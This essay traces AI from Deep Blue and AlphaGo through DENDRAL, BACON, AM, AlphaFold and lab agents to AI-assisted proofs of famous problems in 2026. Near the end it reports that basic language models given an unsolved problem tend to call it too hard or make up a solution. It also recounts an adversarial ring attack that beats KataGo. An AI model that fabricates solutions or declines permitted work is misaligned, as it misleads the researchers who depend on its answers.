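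IBM did not claim much intelligence for Deep Blue. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, said that there was "no psychology at work" in it, according to a message in Humanist's *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*. In a list of common questions about the match on its website, IBM answered "no" when asked whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997) called this surprising and said that IBM seemed to take the term to mean imitating human thought.

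### Racing fruit flies

McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence, was disappointed for a different reason. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly from which geneticists learned much of what they know about heredity. McCarthy thought researchers had misused chess, as if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 on breeding flies for racing and had produced some very fast flies but only a little science.

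McCarthy regretted that programmers had replaced thought with computing power. People divide a chessboard into regions, think about each one and then consider how they affect each other, but programs treated the whole board as one problem. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but existing programs would have too many moves to search deeply. He suggested tournaments with severe limits on computing, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

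Ensmenger explains that chess already had recorded games, ratings and tournaments, so programmers could measure every improvement, and a faster computer made the same program stronger. Language researchers had no such steady success to show their funders. In Ensmenger's view, computer chess therefore drew attention away from more useful ideas and taught researchers little about people or computing.

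This may be too harsh. Intelligent and well-informed people had believed for decades that champion chess required a general mind, and Deep Blue proved them wrong. They could hardly have learned this in any other way than by building a champion that had no other abilities. (Even in people, the link between chess skill and general ability is weak.)

### Why Go was supposed to take another century

After 1997, many people thought Go would be the real test. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory, and captures the other's stones by surrounding them. A typical position has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 30 in chess. Positions are also much harder to score, because all stones are alike and their value depends on other stones, sometimes on the other side of the board.

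In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat people at Go. McCarthy believed that Go programs were weak because they couldn't divide the board into regions, which he considered absolutely necessary. Programs improved after 2006, when they began to judge a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it and counting the wins, but Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that the best of them still played like advanced amateurs. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs, guessed that beating the top players would take about ten more years, but it took two.

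### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, built by Google's London company DeepMind, replaced handwritten scoring like Shannon's with neural networks. These programs contain millions of numbers, which change slightly with each training example so that the answers improve.

One network, the policy network, suggested moves. It trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on the internet, until it could predict the player's next move 57% of the time. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself and became much stronger. A second network, the value network, estimated the chance of winning from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo had played against itself.

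AlphaGo used both networks to guide a search. It repeatedly followed a line of play from the current position, and at each turn it took the move with the highest total of

average result so far + c × P ÷ (1 + N)

where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is how often the search has already tried it, and c sets how much weight to give to exploring. Take c as 1. A promising move with P = 0.4 that has won 52% of the time in 99 tries gets 0.52 + 0.4 ÷ 100, or 0.524. A less obvious one with P = 0.1 and an average of 50% after a single try gets 0.50 + 0.1 ÷ 2, or 0.55, so the search tries that one next. When the line reached a new position, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out to the end, and updated the averages of all the moves that had led there. After many thousands of such lines, it played the move that it had tried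 most often.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. DeepMind reported that the program had considered thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. The term "brute force", which critics had used for Deep Blue's method, therefore fits AlphaGo less well. AlphaGo selected which parts of the board to examine, using knowledge that nobody had written down for it. Dreyfus had believed that no digital computer could do this, though he would hardly have agreed that the networks had fringe consciousness.

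In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of his generation, who expected to lose one game at most. AlphaGo won 4–1. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move players are taught gives away too much territory. Commentators at first took it for a mistake, but the stone proved valuable later in the game. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's policy network had put the chance of a person playing there at about 1 in 10,000, but its search chose the move anyway. Lee said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move persuaded him it was creative.

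Lovelace would have found AlphaGo's move 37 hard to explain. She had written that Babbage's engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do, and no one at DeepMind could have told AlphaGo to play that move. The move was original by any ordinary standard, but AlphaGo's originality was limited to Go.

Lee won the fourth game with a brilliant move that AlphaGo had also given a very low probability. AlphaGo then played badly for several moves before its estimate of its chances of winning fell. A program that played better than almost anyone could still evaluate a position wrongly if its training had not prepared it for that position.

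### In what sense was AlphaZero more general?

AlphaGo had started from human games, but its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, started with only the rules. It used a single network both to suggest moves and to estimate the chance of winning. It played against itself, at first almost at random. After each batch of games, DeepMind's software adjusted the network to better predict the moves that its search had preferred and the eventual winner, so the next games were a little better. The same program learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without advice about strategy.

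AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. As McCarthy had said, champion-level chess did not require as much calculation as Deep Blue had used. Kasparov was delighted, and wrote that AlphaZero's style reflected the truth about chess instead of its programmers' prejudices.

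AlphaZero was far more general than Deep Blue in the sense that its method of learning worked on more than one task. Its designers needed only to supply the rules of another game, whereas Deep Blue's designers would have had to start again to make it play Go.

But AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, and each network began from random play. The network that had mastered chess could not make a sensible move in Go, and what it had learned did not help the Go network. A person who has mastered chess can at least bring to Go an understanding of what it means to plan ahead or to give up something now for an advantage later. AlphaZero also depended on conditions that most tasks, such as learning medicine, lack: exact rules that let it work out the result of any move, a clear winner at the end of each game, and tens of millions of practice games in which losing did no harm.

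### Watson after Jeopardy!

IBM did try to bring a game-playing machine, Watson, into medicine. Watson played *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show that seemed to call for wider abilities than chess because its clues cover almost any subject and are often phrased as puns or riddles. In February 2011 it beat the show's two greatest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, winning $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600.

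Watson searched a large store of text for hundreds of possible answers to each clue, and scored them with more than a hundred different methods. One method might check whether an answer was the right kind of thing, such as a city, and another whether it fitted the dates. Watson combined the scores into a confidence level and buzzed only if it was high enough. It could be badly wrong, as when it answered Toronto to a clue about a city's two airports in the category "U.S. Cities".

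IBM soon announced that Watson would help doctors choose treatments for cancer. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on one such project and then shelved it before doctors used it to treat patients. In 2018 the medical news site *STAT* described internal IBM documents in which specialists complained that another version had recommended unsafe and incorrect treatments. Its trainers had relied largely on a small number of invented patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business.

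A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, which someone has usually already written down. A patient's records are full of gaps and abbreviations, and specialists may disagree about what to do next. A person who knew as much as Watson seemed to know could probably learn to cope with this, but Watson's skill at finding short answers was of little use. Part of the failure was commercial, because IBM promised too much too early. MD Anderson also changed its medical records system during the project. A better-run project might have achieved more, so the episode is weaker evidence than a controlled test would be.

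### Amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that learned largely as AlphaZero did and plays better than any person. Their program played poor Go by ordinary standards, but it won nearly all its games against KataGo.

It did so by exploiting KataGo's failure to defend a ring of stones in time. In Go, a group of connected stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent can't fill both. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and then loses dozens of stones at once. The attack could still succeed even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions for every move.

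It was also simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, practised it and then beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without help from a computer. He beat other superhuman programs in the same way. A weakness in the network could therefore survive any amount of practice against itself, because neither side had learned to attack it.

KataGo's developers added positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker using the same kind of ring still won 65% of its games against a retrained version from December 2023. The developers trained KataGo on that attack too, but another attacker beat a version from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. The training did make wins harder to get, but each new attack needed only a ring of a slightly different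 shape, and people have no trouble with such differences.

Human champions have blind spots too, but no known trick lets an amateur beat the best professional fourteen times out of fifteen. A professional who lost a ring of stones in one game would watch for rings of any shape in the next, while KataGo will keep making the same mistake until somebody retrains it.

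## Have machines that make scientific discoveries been generally intelligent?

Programs began doing parts of scientists' work in the 1960s, but for decades those programs could do little else. Making scientific discoveries might seem a much stronger sign of general intelligence than winning at chess or Go, because people wrote the rules of those games and can tell who won. Scientists have to work out nature's rules from measurements that may be few or wrong, and it can take years to find out whether they have succeeded.

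### DENDRAL and the case for knowledge

In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum was looking for a scientific problem on which to study how people form hypotheses from data. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out the structure of molecules. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) explain in *DENDRAL* that Lederberg also had a practical reason, because he was involved in NASA's search for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds there that no catalogue listed.

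The main instrument was the mass spectrometer, which breaks up molecules with a beam of electrons and records the masses of the pieces. A chemist has to infer which molecule would break into those pieces. The program, called DENDRAL, at first used a very general method to do this. One part listed every plausible arrangement of the atoms, and another predicted the spectrum of each arrangement and compared it with the real one. This worked for small molecules, but larger ones had far too many arrangements to test.

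The team therefore added rules for particular families of molecules. A ketone, for example, has a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom, with a chain of carbons on either side. The carbon and oxygen together have a mass of 28. In the ketone 3-hexanone, the chains have masses of 29 and 43, so the whole molecule has a mass of 100. It tends to break on one side or the other of the carbon-oxygen pair, which gives pieces of mass 29 + 28 = 57 and 43 + 28 = 71. These add up to 128, the mass of the molecule plus 28, because both pieces include the pair. So DENDRAL looked for two peaks that added up to the molecule's mass plus 28. If it found them, along with some other signs, it considered only molecules with a carbon-oxygen pair between chains of the right masses. The formula of 3-hexanone allows 91 arrangements, and DENDRAL's rules left only the correct one.

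Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg estimated in *On Generality and Problem Solving* that such rules could make the program up to 30,000 times faster than it was with its general methods. One compound with 20 carbon atoms had over 14 million possible arrangements. The rules cut these to about 1.3 million, and data from a second instrument, which showed how many methyl groups (each a carbon with three hydrogens) the molecule contained, cut them to one.

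Chemists had supplied much of this knowledge. Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on mass spectrometry, could see how stupid an early version of the program was, and the team began asking what he knew that the program lacked. Alan Duffield, from Djerassi's laboratory, then worked with Bruce Buchanan almost daily to turn chemists' judgement into rules. This experience led the team to what it called the knowledge principle, which holds that competence comes mainly from specific knowledge and that a simple method of reasoning is enough to use it. Moses had drawn a similar lesson from his work on integrals.

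DENDRAL's makers did not claim that it was generally intelligent. They wrote that it was an expert on some families of molecules but "a novice, or worse" in most of chemistry. They thought people were much the same, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert in algebra or mass spectra. That is true of expertise, but a chess master can study algebra, whereas DENDRAL mostly relied on Duffield and Buchanan to give it rules for new families. The team did write a program that derived rules for several new families from the general theory of how molecules break up, but people had supplied the theory. Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg acknowledged in *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL* that DENDRAL's task called for using a scientific theory, not forming one. They started a second program, Meta-DENDRAL, to work on forming theories.

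### BACON rediscovers Kepler's law

Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) took almost the opposite approach in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*. They argued that discovery needs only the general methods that people use on puzzles, not a special ability. Expert methods are of limited use at the frontier of science, because nobody is an expert there yet. Newell had made a similar point when he asked Moses what he would do if he were lost in a forest.

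Their program, BACON, looked for patterns in tables of numbers, using a few simple rules. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other. If one rose as the other fell, it tried multiplying them. If a quantity stayed the same, it reported a law. The table below shows these rules applied to three planets. Distances from the Sun are in multiples of the Earth's distance, and periods (the time a planet takes to go round the Sun) are in years.

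| Planet | Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides them. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for all three planets. This is Kepler's third law, published in 1619. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a later version that also found forms of Ohm's law for electric circuits, Coulomb's law for electric charges and the ideal gas law.

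The obvious objection is that people had done the hard part. They had chosen distance and period as the quantities to compare, and using distances from the Sun meant assuming that the planets go round it. They had also tidied the numbers. Heeffer points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that the first version of BACON worked on three invented planets whose figures fitted the law exactly, though a later one used realistic figures for six real planets.

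Heeffer's best example is the law of refraction, which says how much light bends when it enters water. BACON found that the sines of the light's angles before and after bending are always in the same ratio, but its programmers had told it to look at sines. They had also given it figures for light passing from a vacuum, though nobody could produce a vacuum for such experiments when the law was discovered. For centuries the standard figures had been Ptolemy's. As the angle in air goes up in steps of 10 degrees, his angles in water are 8, 15.5, 22.5, 29 and so on, with each gap half a degree smaller than the last. Real light doesn't follow this pattern, so Ptolemy, or somebody after him, seems to have smoothed the figures by a rule like the one that Prony's workers used for logarithms. A program that looked for the formula that best fit this table would have found the wrong law.

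Simon and his colleagues replied partly by limiting their claim. They had never said that discovery was a single activity. Scientists also design experiments, invent instruments and build theories, and they guessed that finding laws in data took up only 1 to 10% of a scientist's time. But they maintained that BACON had worked from essentially the same data as the historical scientists, and Heeffer shows that this was wrong for refraction.

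Simon also tested whether people search as BACON did. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, he and Yulin Qin gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without saying what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. This supports Simon's view that the program resembled human thought, but it also helps his critics. If four of 14 people can find the law once they have the right two sets of numbers, most of Kepler's achievement must have been something other than finding the formula that relates them.

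### Why AM appeared to work

Neither DENDRAL nor BACON chose its own problems. In 1976 Douglas Lenat finished AM, a mathematics program that did. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that AM started with elementary ideas about sets, plus 250 rules of thumb for inventing concepts and judging how interesting they were. Within an hour it had rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

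*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces how AM got to prime numbers. One of AM's rules was to create a new concept from the overlap between two concepts when some but not all examples of one were also examples of the other. AM found that some numbers had only one pair of factors, as 7 has only 1 and 7, and so it defined the primes. Another rule was to restrict an operation to an interesting special case. When AM added only primes to each other, it kept getting even numbers, and it proposed that every even number is a sum of primes. This is close to Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

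AM soon ran out of good ideas, and no automated super-mathematicians followed, although Haase recalls that it had seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep". Lenat had also done some of the work himself. AM produced lists of identical marks, such as T T T, and Lenat named them "Numbers". Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and that AI researchers too often built impressive programs without making clear the ideas behind them. Some of AM's published rules relied on undefined phrases such as "structurally similar". Lenat largely agreed with the criticism.

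In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute much of AM's success to how it represented concepts. Each concept was a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for "set of sets", for instance, checks that a thing is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Because LISP has its roots in mathematics, many mathematical concepts take only a line or two to write in it, and a small change to one often produces another. As AM's definitions grew to half a page, random changes to them mostly produced rubbish.

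In *EURISKO*, Lenat admitted that AM's success looked much more like a fluke when seen as the result of a match between mathematics and a programming language. When he applied the same methods to inventing new rules of thumb, the results were almost always useless. He concluded that most subjects are like that and that mathematics is the easy exception. If he was right, AM's skill at mathematics is no reason to expect skill at anything else.

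In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) objected that Lenat had given three different explanations and tested none of them. He suspected that AM's rules for judging what was interesting hardly mattered. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had already rediscovered many of AM's concepts, from addition to logarithms, by applying a few operations in every possible way.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, was meant to work in many subjects. Its most famous success was in a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Most players built about 20 huge ships. EURISKO spent about 1,300 hours of computing time on simulated battles and arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. It won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody on the project had ever played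 the game. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a different fleet. But Lenat had written 146 new concepts for the game by hand, and each morning he threw out the bad ideas EURISKO had produced overnight. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%. The program did need supervision. It once created a rule that all machine-written rules were terrible and should be deleted, and only by luck was that rule among the first it deleted.

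### A robot laboratory and a Nobel Prize

Unlike these programs, Adam, a robot built by Ross King and his colleagues at Aberystwyth University in Wales, could do experiments. In 2009 King's team reported in *Science* that Adam had formed hypotheses about yeast and tested them itself.

Biologists knew from yeast's reactions that it must have certain enzymes, but didn't know which genes produced them. Adam searched databases for yeast genes that resembled the genes for the same enzymes in other species. It then grew yeast strains that lacked a suspected gene, with and without particular nutrients, and measured whether the missing gene made the expected difference. It tested 20 hypotheses, and the results supported 12. The team confirmed some of the conclusions by hand.

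Adam could complete the whole research cycle, but only for one kind of question. King's team decided that these genes were worth finding, and gave Adam its model of yeast and the types of hypothesis and experiment it used.

AlphaFold, from DeepMind, made a much more important contribution without doing any experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold starts from the sequence of amino acids and looks up related proteins in other species. If two places in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network trained on known structures combines clues like this into a three-dimensional shape and estimates how accurate each part is likely to be.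 In a 2020 competition on structures that had not yet been published, many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. DeepMind later released predictions for over 200 million proteins.

In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and David Baker won the other half for designing new proteins. A person who had solved a problem this hard would know much other chemistry, but AlphaFold predicts structures and cannot explain what an enzyme is or suggest which protein to study. It also depended on roughly 170,000 structures that people had worked out over half a century. This dependence supports the knowledge principle, although the knowledge came from data instead of conversations with experts.

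### Language models in the laboratory

Large language models are different, because the same model can discuss yeast, proteins and refraction, and can write programs to analyse data. Three projects from 2025 and early 2026 show how laboratories have used these abilities.

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His team had worked on the problem for about ten years and had found, but not yet published, that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. After two days, the system ranked the same answer first. It had access to a 2023 paper by the team about this kind of DNA taking viral tails, which made the answer easier to reach, though the team itself had taken a long time to make the connection.

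Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read the literature, proposed helping cells in the retina to clear away waste, and suggested drugs to test. People did the experiments, and Robin analysed the results, proposed a follow-up and picked out ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil worked on cells in a dish, but many drugs that do so later fail in patients.

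In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, robots tested more than 36,000 of them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. This process cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. People still handled the supplies and improved the procedures, and the result covered only one protein.

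These results are useful, but none compares with AI's solutions to famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) argues that this gap is to be expected, because mathematics follows formal rules, as chess does, while the other sciences depend on experiments whose results no AI can foresee. AlphaFold is a partial counterexample, since it predicted the results of a great many experiments after training on enough earlier ones. People can't foresee the results of truly new experiments either. But a program can check a formal proof in minutes or hours, whereas cells take days to grow and a trial in patients takes years, so even a machine with better ideas than any biologist would have to wait for results. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that language models are worse at scientific reasoning than at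 mathematics, and models have also improved since these three projects.

### Which parts of science have machines done?

If we split research into four parts, the division of labour looks roughly like this:

| System | Choosing the question | Forming the hypothesis | Running the experiment | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL | People | Program | People | Program, then chemists |
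| BACON | People | Program | People, long before | Program |
| AM | Program, within mathematics | Program | None needed | Program and Lenat |
| Adam | People | Robot | Robot | Robot, then people |
| AlphaFold | People | Program | People | People |
| AI co-scientist | People | Program | People | People |
| Robin | People | Program | People | Program and people |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | People | Program | Robots, with some help | Program and people |

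Machines were forming hypotheses in the 1960s, and the robot Adam was running experiments by 2009. Newer systems do both in a much wider range of subjects, and a language model doesn't require someone like Duffield to spend months turning a chemist's knowledge into rules.

Choosing the question is the part of scientific discovery that has changed least. AM did it fifty years ago, but only among concepts close to the ones it started with, and Lenat decided which of its ideas were worth reporting. A language model can easily list a hundred open questions about the retina, but picking the ones that deserve two years of a laboratory's time is harder. Testing whether a machine can pick them is harder still, because a laboratory would have to spend the two years. Wang had a milder version of this problem, since most of the theorems his program produced were trivial.

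## What has AI now done in mathematics, and what did people conclude from it?

Machines have gone much further in mathematics than in the laboratory. In July 2024 the best AI systems just missed a gold medal in a competition for school pupils. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### From the Olympiad to First Proof

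The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two days for some of the best school pupils in the world. The problems don't require university mathematics, but each requires an idea the pupils haven't been taught. In 2024 two DeepMind programs solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof, which solved three of them, searched for proofs written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. It learned from the proofs it found, much as the related program AlphaZero learned from its games. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some answers took up to three days, while the pupils had four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

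A year later, large language models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. The questions and answers were both in ordinary language, and the models finished within the pupils' time limit.

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in an afternoon. A team of mathematicians set up a test called First Proof to see how well AI does on problems that come up in research. In the June 2026 round, which Howlett (2026) describes in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems out of ten. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. The graders accepted proofs with small, easily repaired flaws, and some proofs were borderline. The models were good at finding obscure references and persisting with tedious work. One of them carried out a strategy that the people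 who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious. The models also produced a lot of rubbish, which experts had to sort from the good answers.

The June round of First Proof tested only publicly available models. In a pilot round in February, the companies' internal efforts had done far better than their public models, so the June results probably understated what the companies could already do.

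### Problems that nobody had solved

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid has nearly 2n. Erdős found a grid in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that for large n, the number of pairs in any arrangement stays below n^1.01, or n to any other fixed power above 1. In May 2026 an AI system disproved this, which means that some arrangements exceed such a power for arbitrarily large n. Nine experts checked the argument of about a hundred pages by reading it over a weekend, according to *Who verifies the verifier?*, but nobody could do that for every proof an AI might produce.

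In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One concerned a group of people in which every pair is linked by one of k colours. If the group is large enough, three of its members must all be linked to each other by the same colour. Six people are enough with two colours, and 17 with three. OpenAI's model proved that the number needed grows faster than exponentially as k increases. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote that he hadn't necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime.

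Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, noticed that AI had solved nearly all of its most famous problems by finding counterexamples, as with Erdős's conjecture. He was cautious about what this meant, because a theorem can look like an example if you phrase it strangely. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. You could say that he found an example of a number that is "large enough", but the hard part was proving the result for every odd number beyond it.

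Gowers also doubted that the models were better than people at every part of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would then have already produced a flood of results. He expected his remarks to become outdated quickly. Eight weeks later a flood of results did appear, and several of the biggest that autumn were proofs rather than counterexamples.

### Navier–Stokes and the October release

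The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, and one of these Millennium Problems asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. The alternative is that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the cost at no less than about $15 million in computing for a solution of 166 pages. (Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin.)

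The approach came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explained how it works for some closely related equations. You start with a flow and add small, very fine ripples. The flow amplifies the ripples until they take over, then you add finer ones, and so on. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used AI to get most of the way to the result with this method. They had been reworking the arguments for weeks when they were forced to publish early. Buckmaster and OpenAI gave different accounts of what happened, but nobody disputes that both efforts built on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

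OpenAI released a 166-page written proof together with a Lean proof. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two don't correspond, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean proof therefore settles the question but doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the speed can become infinite even with no outside force.

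On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 results, *Quanta Magazine* counted 377, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. Häggström's count is consistent with the other two if many results came with more than one manuscript, but he describes each manuscript as solving a separate open problem. Roughly 370 results is the safer figure.

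One of them was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems, no efficient program can find approximate answers even slightly better than those the standard methods give. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. She told him the paper read as if its writer were on psychedelics, and that nobody could get through it without AI help. A day after the release, it seemed that no one had understood more than a few of the proofs, and only some of them had a Lean version.

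### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln x for every whole number from 2 to a million gives a prediction of about 78,627 primes. There are 78,498, so the prediction is off by 129. The hypothesis implies that the error up to any number n never gets much larger than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

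OpenAI's October release had included a weaker version of the hypothesis, with the 7/8 power of n in place of the square root. For the primes up to 10¹⁶, the weaker version allows an error of roughly 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10⁸.

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude, Anthropic's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that claimed proofs appear every year and are almost always wrong, but that Alpöge was a serious number theorist. Written versions of the proof had run to more than 250,000 pages, so he released it only as about 17 million lines of Lean code.

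A very short Lean proof shows what such code does. The Logic Theorist's theorem 2.45, that if "p or q" is false, then p is false, takes one line in Lean, including its proof:

`theorem t (p q : Prop) : ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p := fun h hp => h (Or.inl hp)`

The part before `:=` is the statement. In the rest, `h` stands for the assumption that "p or q" is false, and `hp` for the assumption that p is true. `Or.inl hp` turns the second assumption into "p or q", which contradicts the first, so p can't be true. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts the line only if every step follows from its rules. This check doesn't depend on what p and q mean, and it works the same way on 17 million lines as on one.

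Four things could still go wrong with such a proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses each. The code might state the wrong theorem, but the statement was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, where experts had vetted it. The code might not run, but dozens of people ran it. It might prove something that only resembles the hypothesis, but two separate programs confirmed that the statements were identical. Or it might exploit a bug in Lean, but it was accepted by several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. A day after the announcement, the communities declared full confidence in the result.

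Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and found no errors. He also began a guide for human readers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a 265-page draft of the guide, which reduces the argument to thirteen statements without fully proving any of them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. It was over 200 times shorter than the first, so most of the original length was not due to the difficulty of the problem. They also made a more readable edition of 300,000 lines.

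Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a separate proof on the same day that Alpöge's appeared. It was a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo said the draft was far from ready.

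On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two similar quantities. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large table can be calculated quickly. Under the conjecture, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers had treated the conjecture as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem since the late 1970s. That problem, which was still open, asks roughly whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

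### How the systems work, and what people did

Each of these systems is built around a large language model. The model first learns to predict text, including a great deal of mathematics. It then practises on problems whose answers a program can check, and is adjusted to make successful reasoning more likely. Given a new problem, it writes out its reasoning at length, trying and abandoning approaches along the way. A basic model given an unsolved problem tends to say it is too hard or make up a solution, so developers add other models that check the work and send it back. Howlett describes this as a large part of recent progress. When the proof is written in Lean, Lean's kernel can reject any false step.

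AlphaGo also combined a network's suggestions with a way of testing them, but it could only play Go. Deep Blue and MACSYMA were narrower in another way, because people had written Deep Blue's chess knowledge and MACSYMA's methods of integration by hand. Nobody wrote a part of Claude for prime numbers, and models of the same kind write essays and code and hold conversations. Some of those other abilities, which MACSYMA lacked, were useful for the mathematics itself. Moshkovitz asked an OpenAI model to explain parts of the Unique Games paper to her. Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of Claude and two other systems, and used Claude to run his checks.

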